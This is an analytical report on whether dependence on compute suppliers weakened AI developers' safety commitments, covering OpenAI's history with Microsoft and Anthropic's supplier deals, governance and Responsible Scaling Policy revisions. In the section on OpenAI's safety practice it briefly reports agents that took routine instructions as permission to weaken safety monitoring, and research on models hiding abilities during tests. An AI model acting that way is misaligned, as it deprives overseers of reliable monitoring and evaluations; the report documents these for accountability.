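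Anthropic blacked out large parts of its agreements before publishing them, including Google's revenue targets and the size of Amazon's capacity milestones. An assessor should ask for these figures first, because they would show how long Anthropic could pause before it began to lose funding from its suppliers.

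## Applying the test to OpenAI and Microsoft

Anthropic blacked out some of the most revealing figures in its contracts. OpenAI has published even less, but a lawsuit has revealed years of its private dealings with Microsoft. OpenAI and Microsoft are also the AI industry's nearest match to a client with a single patron. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider from 2019 until January 2025, with an exception for Oracle in 2024.

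Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued the company in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its charitable mission and Microsoft of helping. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reviewed more than 200 documents from the case and cautions that the exhibits are a partial record chosen to support Musk's claims. Messages in which Microsoft urged caution could be missing. The terms of Microsoft's investments are better established, because the judge treated them as undisputed in a January 2026 order, published as FindLaw's *Musk v. Altman*, along with the basic facts of OpenAI's founding and Musk's donations. The evidence for the other episodes comes mainly from exhibits, testimony, press reports and the companies' own announcements.

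Nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and the judge accepted their advisory verdict on 18 May. Fortune (2026) reports that the claim against Microsoft failed too. Because the court never decided whether Musk was right, the dismissal is not evidence for or against Microsoft.

The terms between the companies changed several times. The first three rows below come from the court order and GeekWire, and the last two from OpenAI's announcements (2025, 2026).

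| Date | What OpenAI gained | What Microsoft gained |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1bn and a supercomputer | Exclusive supply of cloud computing, a one-year exclusive licence for one model, and up to $20bn of profits |
| March 2021 | Up to $2bn and more computing capacity | Wider commercial rights and up to $12bn |
| January 2023 | $10bn and more computing capacity | Wider rights and up to $60bn, rising 20% a year from 2025 |
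| October 2025 | Support for its new corporate structure, and freedom to buy compute without offering Microsoft the business first | About 27% of the company, $250bn in cloud orders, and rights to its models through 2032 |
| April 2026 | Freedom to sell all its products through any cloud, and a cap on the revenue it shares | Payments through 2030 whatever OpenAI's technology achieves |

### The veto of 2019

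Until its 2019 deal with Microsoft, OpenAI could change suppliers fairly easily. In 2016 it moved from Amazon to Microsoft after a quarrel over terms, and in 2017, when Microsoft balked at the cost of a much larger project, OpenAI went to Google.

Microsoft's investment also affected a promise in OpenAI's 2018 charter. OpenAI had promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious rival that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI). The charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Staff called the promise the merge-and-assist clause. According to an internal OpenAI memo of June 2019, Microsoft's investment came with approval rights over "Major Decisions", including any merger. Such decisions needed the consent of limited partners who had put in most of the money. Microsoft had put in 85 percent, so it had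 an effective veto.

Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, had put the clause at the top of a list of safety demands, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had agreed to it. The story comes from a New Yorker investigation of April 2026, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*. As the deal was closing, Amodei found the provision that let Microsoft block mergers. Altman denied it existed, and Amodei read it aloud. Altman says he doesn't remember this. Amodei now runs Anthropic, a rival company, so his account needs some caution, but the memo supports him about the provision itself.

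The veto weakened the promise because OpenAI's board could no longer merge with a safer rival without Microsoft's agreement. The charter's wording stayed the same, and OpenAI could still have helped a rival in other ways. Microsoft's influence came through a formal right, and the evidence for that is strong. The evidence that Microsoft was targeting the safety clause is much weaker, because an investor that supplies 85 percent of the money would normally want a say over mergers. OpenAI has never invoked the clause, so nobody knows whether Microsoft would have blocked a merger.

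### The $100 million target

By early 2021 Altman was negotiating for more money. He told Microsoft by email that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can".

The pressure to sell became more specific in 2022. Mira Murati, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote in her notes that the goal people mentioned most that year was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told staff that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its technology chief, Kevin Scott, required that revenue to justify the next investment, which could reach $10 billion. OpenAI hired more salespeople and expanded its business with large companies.

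This is good evidence that Microsoft's money changed OpenAI's priorities through a condition on aid. But nobody has identified a safety commitment that OpenAI dropped to reach the target, so it is not evidence of erosion. Murati was also repeating Altman's account of what Microsoft had said. A chief executive who wants a sales drive may find it useful to attribute the demand to an investor, much as Kekkonen's critics suspect he used the Soviet note of 1961 to his own advantage.

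Altman also sought Microsoft's views without being pressed. In January 2023 he texted Nadella to ask whether he had "any preference" about when to start charging for ChatGPT, and Nadella replied that sooner was best. Altman wanted to hurry because OpenAI had run out of capacity. The exchange had nothing to do with safety, but a developer that asks its patron about the timing of a launch learns what the patron wants.

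### GPT-4 in India

In 2021 OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before their first release. Microsoft says they did this "well ahead of regulation" and that the board reviewed GPT-4. This supports the view that dependence can strengthen safety, since Microsoft, as the patron, helped create a check on both its client's products and its own.

Microsoft then bypassed the check in 2022 by testing an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the board had reviewed it. The New Yorker found that OpenAI had advised against the test, according to a summary by the Indian news outlet Madhyamam. In 2024 a Microsoft spokesman first denied to The New York Times that the test had used OpenAI's technology, then confirmed that it had and that the board had approved it only afterwards.

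Altman briefed OpenAI's directors for many hours without mentioning any of this. One of them, Tasha McCauley, heard about "the breach" from an employee as she left a meeting. Denmark's parliament had also learned of the weapons in Greenland from someone other than the leader who should have told it.

Of the episodes before 2025, this one comes closest to meeting the full standard for erosion through dependence. The companies formally kept the promise but did not apply it. Microsoft could act alone because it already had the model and the right to use it, the situation in which Elias found that patrons have the most leverage. OpenAI apparently wanted to wait, so the test would probably not have happened if Microsoft had needed its consent. The link to compute is doubtful. Microsoft's power came from its licence to the model, and compute mattered because OpenAI had granted the licence in return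 for computing power and money.

The effects were small at the time. But Fortune (2023) reports that users in India seem to have used the chatbot months before February 2023, when it told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and wanted to escape its search engine. OpenAI had also warned Microsoft against putting GPT-4 into Bing too quickly, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Siasat Daily's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*, so on both occasions Microsoft, the supplier, was in more of a hurry than OpenAI.

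### A fifth of the compute

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, potentially worth more than a billion dollars. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it told the New Yorker that the team got between 1 and 2 percent, and one researcher said most of that was on the oldest machines. Researchers believed OpenAI was keeping the better hardware for products that made money, which the company disputes.

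If those accounts are right, OpenAI did not keep a very specific safety commitment. Microsoft's influence is harder to find, and no known message from the company mentions the commitment. OpenAI was short of chips and Microsoft was its only large source, so exclusivity probably made the promise harder to keep. But when Jan Leike, who helped lead the team, complained to Murati, she told him the commitment had never been realistic. If managers never expected to keep it, it could have failed with any number of suppliers.

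### The firing and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's main safeguard against commercial pressure was its nonprofit board, which controlled the company and could dismiss its chief executive. On Friday 17 November 2023 the board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid". Microsoft learned of the decision 10 to 15 minutes before he did.

By the next evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary, ready to register on Monday morning. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that the company could use it to "support Sam in whatever way is needed". Microsoft estimated that taking on OpenAI's team and matching their pay and unvested shares would cost about $25 billion. On Sunday night Nadella announced that he was ready to hire Altman and key colleagues.

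More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs. On Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had removed him stepped down.

During the talks, Altman asked Microsoft's executives what they thought of possible new directors. Nadella rejected one name, and Scott wrote "Strong strong no". According to GeekWire's report of the trial, Nadella opposed Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. One person Nadella suggested, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, joined the board in March 2024. Smith called it "too risky" to let Larry Summers decide Altman's future, but Summers was appointed anyway.

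Nadella gave a more modest account in court. He said he had objected to Greene and Gordon because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, that Altman and other insiders had asked for his views, and that the board could have ignored his views. According to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*, he had no warning of the firing and couldn't get a clear explanation from directors. He mainly wanted to stop the team from going to a rival. In an earlier deposition he said that hiring them was "definitely not my preferred thing". GeekWire's account of the exhibits mentions no demand from him that the board reinstate Altman.

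The staff revolt also began before Microsoft offered anyone a job. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its head of research, Jakub Pachocki, had resigned by Friday night, and Scott wrote that weekend of a "whole horde" of employees who said they would follow. They had their own reasons, including loyalty to Altman and the value of their shares. Microsoft made their threat more believable by giving them somewhere to go without losing money. Palau's furloughed workers similarly turned on the defenders of the nuclear ban. But OpenAI's staff could have found work at other companies, so the board might well have lost even if Microsoft had not helped them.

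It is also unclear how far the board was defending safety. Emmett Shear, the interim chief executive it appointed, said publicly that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and director, had assembled about seventy pages of messages and other material on Altman's conduct, much of it about his honesty. McCauley and another director, Helen Toner, testified that they learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. But some of the complaints about honesty also concerned safety. The New Yorker lists misleading statements about safety requirements among them, and Fortune (2025) describes the firing as a matter of leadership and communication, particularly on safety.

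There is strong evidence that Microsoft backed Altman against the board, but at best moderate evidence that OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft decided the outcome. Nothing published suggests that Microsoft screened directors for their views on safety. The board kept its legal power, but later directors had seen most of those who used it to fire Altman lose their seats.

In December 2023, a month after Altman's return, OpenAI adopted its first Preparedness Framework. According to The Edge Singapore, Altman and his managers would decide on releases, but the board could reverse their decisions. OpenAI added this formal safety commitment soon after Microsoft had shown how much informal influence it had. How effective the board's power is depends on whether directors would use it against a chief executive with Microsoft's support.

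### Loosening the tie

Microsoft's hold on OpenAI weakened in stages. Stanford Law School's *AI Partnerships Beyond Control Lessons from the OpenAI-Microsoft Saga* (2025) notes that Microsoft allowed OpenAI to use Oracle's capacity in June 2024 and gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July. In January 2025 Microsoft exchanged its exclusivity for a right of first refusal on new capacity.

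OpenAI still needed Microsoft's approval to turn its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation, a more conventional kind of company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. An investment led by the Japanese company SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the conversion by the end of 2025. Microsoft had no votes on OpenAI's board, but one of its executives testified that its approval rights from 2019 covered the conversion. Microsoft could have held up both the conversion and the investment.

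As Wagner's model would predict, Microsoft used this position to bargain over commercial terms, including its stake, cloud orders and rights to OpenAI's technology. The companies closed the deal on 28 October 2025. Six days later OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon.

#### The end of the AGI clause

One of the commercial terms was also a safety commitment. Since 2019 OpenAI had licensed only its "pre-AGI" technology to Microsoft. If OpenAI's board declared that the company had built AGI, Microsoft would lose access to later models, so the nonprofit could in principle withhold its most powerful system from its patron. The clause also gave OpenAI leverage, and Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration.

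The October 2025 deal required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI. The panel could have made a declaration more trustworthy, but a declaration would now have much less effect, because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models would run through 2032 and include models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The panel's verdict could still end OpenAI's revenue payments and some of Microsoft's exclusive rights.

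What remained of the AGI clause lasted six months. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) cites a joint statement from February 2026 in which the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for judging it were unchanged. In April they made the payments independent of OpenAI's technological progress, which Willison reads as the end of the clause. Another technology writer, Siegler, thinks OpenAI gave up the clause so it could sell its models through Amazon.

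The best-documented erosion in the relationship is OpenAI's loss of its contractual right to withhold an AGI system from Microsoft, a change the companies published. OpenAI gave up the right in October 2025, in a deal that needed Microsoft's consent. It made the deal to depend less on its patron, but lost one of its few protections against that patron.

Losing the AGI clause may matter less than it appears. A 2023 agreement reportedly treated AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors, a threshold that has little to do with how dangerous the systems are. It is also hard to say what a less dependent OpenAI would have done, because without Microsoft's licence it would have had no clause to give up.

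OpenAI has gained other kinds of leverage. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total. Nadella testified that Microsoft knew early on that it was taking "a massive dependency on OpenAI".

### Whether safety practice improved

OpenAI's safety practice should have improved after January 2025 if pressure from Microsoft was the main thing holding it back. The starting point was low. The Decoder describes a report that OpenAI squeezed safety testing of GPT-4o, released in May 2024, into one week. Leike resigned that month and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

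OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, three months after Microsoft's exclusivity ended. The changes went in both directions:

- **Timing of tests.** The 2023 version required tests whenever effective compute doubled. The new one mostly ties them to planned releases, though it also covers important systems that OpenAI uses only internally.
- **Dangers covered.** OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk. It added AI self-improvement, and began research on other dangers, such as models that hide their abilities during tests.
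- **Release conditions.** The new version requires a written case that safeguards are sufficient before OpenAI releases a model with "high" capability. It also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it says so publicly and judges that this would not meaningfully add to the overall risk.

The permission to follow a rival counts as erosion under the rule used here, because the 2023 text would have required OpenAI to hold back in that situation and the 2025 text might not. The wording of the permission suggests that competition, not Microsoft, caused the change. OpenAI did apply the stricter part of the framework in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as having high biological capability and added safeguards, although it lacked definitive evidence that the agent had reached that level.

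OpenAI kept reorganising its safety teams after it gained more compute suppliers. It dissolved the superalignment team in May 2024, when it still relied heavily on Microsoft. It had several suppliers by February 2026, when it disbanded the successor team after 16 months, according to The Next Web. Later that year it merged its safety teams with research, and the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left. In a memo seen by WIRED, the chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that "release cycles have come down greatly". The merger might still help, since OpenAI said it would give safety staff a more direct role in launch decisions.

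By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. On 20 October it described two more, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. These disclosures are hard to compare with OpenAI's record in 2023, when its agents were far less capable and it had no similar practice of publishing incidents. A longer list may reflect worse control, more openness or both. Publishing embarrassing failures is itself a kind of safety practice, and OpenAI has probably improved at it.

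David Robinson, who had led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, was much more critical. He resigned and argued in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026 that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wanted the kind of rigour used at nuclear plants. He objected mainly to OpenAI's habit of releasing systems and then fixing what goes wrong, which "guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety measures. The published accounts of his essay do not mention pressure from any supplier.

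The same week, Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) reported that OpenAI had delayed a model release over safety concerns, and The News International reported that the company was pausing training. A delay costs money, so it is stronger evidence of commitment than a rewritten policy. The strength of that evidence depends on how long the delay lasted and how much OpenAI lost by it.

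OpenAI's safety practice changed after its tie to Microsoft loosened, but it did not clearly get stronger. This is evidence against Microsoft having been the main obstacle. It is weaker evidence about dependence in general, because OpenAI replaced one dominant supplier with several and now has contracts with them totaling more than $700 billion. Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money OpenAI needed, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. A company with such large bills has reason to release quickly even if no single supplier can give it orders.

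Dependence on Microsoft may also have had effects on OpenAI that outlast it, as Moon would expect of a long-dependent client. OpenAI expanded its sales organisation to meet a target that Altman attributed to Microsoft. Robinson's criticism isn't enough to establish whether this changed the company's culture, because he joined only in 2023, when Microsoft had been its main backer for almost four years, though he described himself as one of its longest-serving employees.

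## Applying the test to Anthropic and its suppliers

Anthropic rents compute from companies that compete with one another, so none of them has had the hold over it that Microsoft once had over OpenAI. Those companies also have known positions on chip exports and AI laws, and they don't always agree. An assessor therefore has several chances to check whether Anthropic follows its patrons' positions.

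### Who can vote

Anthropic's owners have very different voting rights. The share classes below come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and the board seats come from Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*.

| Shares | Holder | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Class T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors |
| Class F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, enough to elect the other three |
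| Class A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | The remaining 49.9% |
| Class E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| Class N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it |

The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in Anthropic. They choose new trustees, so suppliers have no say in that choice either.

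Suppliers own Class N shares, which generally gain a vote if a supplier sells them to an unrelated buyer. On 20 November 2026, Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Microsoft and the manufacturers Micron and TSMC bought $26 billion of these shares alongside the stock market listing. Amazon did not take part, but its earlier investments left it with 14.6 percent of Anthropic, above the 12 percent cap that it can waive. Google held 13.4 percent.

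These rules stop suppliers from voting out a director who wants to delay a model. Nothing published gives any of them a veto like the one Microsoft obtained over OpenAI's mergers in 2019. Anthropic blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts, but as Rijo explains, American rules allow this only for terms that a company treats as confidential and immaterial. A supplier's right to block or force a release would be hard to call immaterial.

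Voting rules don't affect supply. Google doesn't need a vote to deliver chips late or charge more in its next contract, and the trustees can't excuse Anthropic from its minimum payments. Zinner notes that suppliers have contractual rights over when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent, though the existence of those rights isn't evidence that anyone has used them to pressure Anthropic.

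The listing weakened one of these levers, Google's earlier offer of $20 billion in conditional financing. Google bought about $10 billion in shares, which counted towards that sum, so Anthropic now has about half of it in hand. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion in total from the share sales.

Anthropic's founders and employees are the people best placed to override the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that together they can overrule it, and that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Before the listing, the company's charter gave other shareholders no way to override the trust, and one of its four board seats was vacant, according to loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. Because founders and employees own shares that gain value as Anthropic grows, they could come to want what its suppliers want without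 hearing from a supplier, much as OpenAI's staff sided with Sam Altman partly for reasons of their own.

### Nvidia and chip exports

Nvidia wants to sell advanced chips to China, and Anthropic has campaigned for years to stop it. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that China's recent progress made the controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". In April Anthropic supported the diffusion rule, a Biden administration regulation that limited chip exports to most of the world, and asked for parts of it to be stricter. It said smugglers had hidden chips in fake baby bumps and among live lobsters, and Nvidia accused Anthropic of telling "tall tales". In June Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said.

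On 18 November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of Microsoft cloud capacity running on Nvidia chips.

Amodei criticised chip sales to China at least as harshly after Nvidia invested in Anthropic as he had before. In December President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Amodei told Bloomberg in Davos on 20 January 2026 that the sales were "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". He wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published the same month, that the United States should "absolutely not be selling chips" to the Chinese Communist Party. Nvidia still bought shares in the November 2026 listing.

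This is good evidence that Anthropic did not defer to Nvidia in public in the months after the deal, but weaker evidence that it is independent of its suppliers in general. Anthropic runs much of its work on chips designed by Google and Amazon, which compete with Nvidia's. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft supported the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over Chinese ones for advanced chips. Anthropic could therefore annoy one supplier while agreeing with two others. Export controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals and may leave more chips for American developers.

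Anthropic gave up some money for its views on China. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based, and an executive told the *Financial Times* that this would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. That makes its position more credible than speeches alone would, although the decision did not offend Nvidia. Outsiders also can't tell from public statements how hard Anthropic's lobbyists argued in private.

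### State and federal AI bills

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have generally wanted light regulation and one set of national rules. Anthropic's best-known disagreements with them concerned two California bills and a proposal in Congress.

| Date | Proposal | Anthropic | Suppliers and their trade groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | SB 1047, which required safety plans for the largest models and let California's attorney general sue | Wrote that, after amendments, "its benefits likely outweigh its costs" | Google opposed it, as did Chamber of Progress, a trade group with funding from Amazon and Google |
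| June 2025 | A ten-year ban on state AI regulation | Amodei called it "far too blunt an instrument" in *The New York Times* | Lobbyists for Amazon, Google and Microsoft urged the Senate to pass it, the *Financial Times* reported |
| September 2025 | SB 53, which made large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents | Endorsed it | Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association opposed it |

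Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on state regulation from a budget bill. In February 2026 Anthropic also gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI regulation.

Anthropic came closest to softening in July 2024, before any of the positions in the table. It asked California's legislators to remove most of the enforcement that SB 1047 allowed before a disaster had happened, and to drop a planned state agency for advanced models. It argued that nobody yet knew enough about AI safety to write detailed rules. Amazon and Google had by then invested billions of dollars in the company, and a developer trying to please its suppliers might have made the same requests. But Anthropic later called the amended bill worthwhile while Google still opposed it, which such a developer probably would not have done.

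Over the next eighteen months, Anthropic's public support for regulation became firmer as its compute commitments grew, which counts against the idea that dependence had silenced it. But SB 53 required much less than SB 1047, and Anthropic already published most of what it required. The law therefore asked for little change from Anthropic, and it put the same duties on rivals that had promised less. The suppliers may also have cared little about a state transparency law, much as a patron state may care little about a routine United Nations resolution. Nobody has published a request from Amazon, Google or Microsoft that Anthropic change its position, and all three went on selling to it.

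### The SpaceX lease

Early in 2026 Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, called Anthropic "evil" and "misanthropic". *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that on 6 May SpaceX agreed to lease Anthropic a data centre in Memphis, Colossus 1, which has about 220,000 Nvidia processors.

Both companies had commercial reasons to forget the insults. Anthropic was badly short of compute. According to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), Amodei said that its revenue and usage had grown in the first quarter at a pace that would multiply them by 80 in a year. SpaceX had moved its own training to a newer site, and its chatbot Grok did not use all of the old site's capacity. SpaceX was also preparing to sell shares and wanted a famous customer to show investors.

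Musk gave a further reason in posts that Willison quotes. He wrote that he had spent time with senior Anthropic staff to learn how they ensured that Claude, the company's AI model, was good for humanity, and "was impressed". He added that SpaceX would supply AI companies that took the right steps, but that it kept a right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's models harmed humanity.

#### Whether the right exists

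No published contract contains that right. Roytburg found that the companies' announcement did not mention it. According to the passage of SpaceX's 20 May prospectus that Willison (2026) reproduced, the price was $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June while capacity was growing, and either side could leave on 90 days' notice. The total is in the title of Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

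The contract has stayed private. *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors) reports that staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the contract. A company can leave out an ordinary business contract unless its business depends substantially on that contract. This one was worth about $15 billion a year to SpaceX, whose total revenue in 2025 was $18.7 billion. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that SpaceX justified leaving it out by pointing to the 90-day exit. Anthropic filed 33 exhibits with its own prospectus in October, and Rijo's list of them includes no SpaceX contract.

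A private clause or side letter could still exist, but for now only Musk's post supports the claim. He may not need a special right anyway. By October the deal had grown into two agreements worth up to $120.5 billion. Either company can give notice to end the first agreement from January 2027 and the second from March, and *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates that SpaceX could be out of both by the end of May. A separate safety right would matter mainly before those dates, or if it allowed SpaceX to act in less than 90 days.

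#### What the right would do

If the right exists, SpaceX might strengthen Anthropic's restraint, as the United States strengthened South Korea's when it stopped the country's reprocessing plant. But Musk named no test, threshold or outside judge, whereas Washington specified the plant it wanted cancelled and the reactor credits it would refuse. He also controls a rival AI developer, so he could present a commercial decision as a safety decision, and Anthropic would have no agreed standard to cite in objecting.

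His later remarks were openly commercial. On 28 May, he said that SpaceX might take the capacity back if compute became "super tight" (Jain, 2026, *Elon Musk Warns SpaceX Could Pull Back Anthropic’s $45B AI Compute Deal*). A few days later, he explained the short lease by saying "we might need the compute back" (Malik, 2026, *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*).

Carrying out a threat to cut Anthropic off would probably cost SpaceX a lot of revenue. One unnamed customer provided $5.0 billion, or 34.5 percent, of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and Bloomberg has reported that this customer is Anthropic. An analyst told Roytburg that Musk would not want billions of dollars' worth of processors sitting idle. Another, Gene Munster, gave the deal an 80 percent chance of lasting two years and attributed the other 20 percent to Musk's habit of changing his mind. The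 chance of a cut-off (p in the earlier inequality) therefore depends unusually heavily on Musk's mood. Anthropic's managers have a reason to avoid offending him, but nobody has identified a safety promise they changed or a test they skipped to keep him happy.

A cut-off could quickly affect Anthropic's customers. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that Anthropic planned to use the capacity mainly to answer its subscribers' requests. Anthropic would have three months' notice to move that work onto machines it uses for research.

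### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how dangerous they might be. Each level required certain safeguards. If a model reached a level before Anthropic had the matching safeguards, the company would pause training or hold the model back until it did.

The early revisions made smaller changes. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between some rounds of testing from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval led to rushed work. It also admitted that it had finished one round three days late. By the rule used here, the longer interval is a minor erosion with a reasonable explanation.

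A change in May 2025 mattered more. The third safety level required Anthropic to protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. On 14 May Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers this protection had to stop. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under third-level protection. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, accused Anthropic of quietly weakening the requirement just before it took effect. The edit was an erosion, because under the old wording a gap in protection against such insiders could have delayed the release. But Anthropic also tightened its practice that month by applying the stricter level to Opus 4 before establishing that the model needed it.

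#### Weights on other companies' machines

Dependence on suppliers may have made Anthropic's security promise harder to keep without anyone changing the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued this in November 2025 in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, but its model weights sit in data centres run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which build rival models. Habryka reasoned that a determined group inside one of those companies, backed by its executives, could probably reach the weights, and that Anthropic could not be more secure than the data centres it rented.

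Habryka had no inside knowledge of the safeguards, and the argument depends on whether the promise covers a supplier that attacks its own customer. A cloud company would risk ruin if it were caught stealing from clients. Still, if Habryka is right, Anthropic kept the wording of a promise that it could not fully apply, and its dependence on suppliers was enough to cause this, even if no supplier threatened it, hinted at anything or knew about the promise.

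#### The end of the promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published the third version of its policy, which dropped the promise to pause unilaterally whenever its safeguards fell behind. According to *Time*, it would now consider a delay only if its leaders thought both that Anthropic was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it believed the whole industry should do, and moved several of the strictest safeguards into the second category.

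Anthropic also added commitments to publish a roadmap of safety goals and to report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside reviewers in some cases. These commitments make it easier for outsiders to see how the company judges its own models. But a report does not stop the company from releasing a model, and Anthropic described the roadmap's goals as public targets, not hard commitments.

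The company gave several reasons for the change. It said that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, that governments had not passed the rules it once hoped its example would encourage, and that the highest levels of security might be impossible without government help. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, put most weight on competition, telling *Time* that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while rivals went ahead. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, saw a draft and thought the change showed that Anthropic was going into "triage mode" because safety methods were not keeping pace. Painter worried that danger could now rise gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm.

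Neither Anthropic nor Painter blamed suppliers, but there is a circumstantial case that compute contracts contributed. Three months earlier, Anthropic had committed to buy $30 billion of capacity from Microsoft. In March it signed a financing agreement with Google partly tied to revenue targets, as Zinner describes, and in April and May its large minimum-payment contracts with Google and Amazon began. Those contracts don't let Anthropic withdraw for a safety pause, so as it prepared to sign them, it had a financial reason to stop promising a pause of unknown length.

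Timing and motive support the argument that dependence on suppliers influenced Anthropic's policy revision, but there is no evidence of how it did so. An internal estimate of what a pause would cost, written in the winter of 2025–26 and shown to the people revising the policy, would strengthen the argument considerably, as would a draft contract in which Anthropic asked for a safety exception and a supplier refused. Without such documents, competition is the better explanation, since Anthropic's leaders cited it openly and it would have applied even if the company had owned all its data centres.

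Anthropic's governance did not stop the company from withdrawing its promise to pause. Under the policy's rules, the board approves changes after consulting the trust. According to Zinner, the trust gained the right to elect four of the seven directors in the same month that the company withdrew the promise. Limiting a supplier to non-voting shares can stop it from imposing a change, but does not prevent a change that the directors support.

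Anthropic still kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave selected organisations access first so that they could repair their systems. Anthropic said this restriction went beyond what its scaling policy required. But Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom were among the first organisations given access, so the case is a poor test of whether Anthropic would withhold a model from its suppliers.

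Anthropic's position on a wider slowdown is more conditional. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of AI companies, reads the October prospectus as accepting outside evaluators inside the company but postponing other measures to control the pace of AI development until the whole industry adopts them. Anthropic also told investors that its business would lose to rivals if it failed to use AI to improve its own AI. Mowshowitz thinks the document understates how much Anthropic would give up for safety. A prospectus combines a sales pitch with legal warnings, so it is an imperfect guide to what managers would do in a crisis.

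### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, announced on X that he was resigning. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him.

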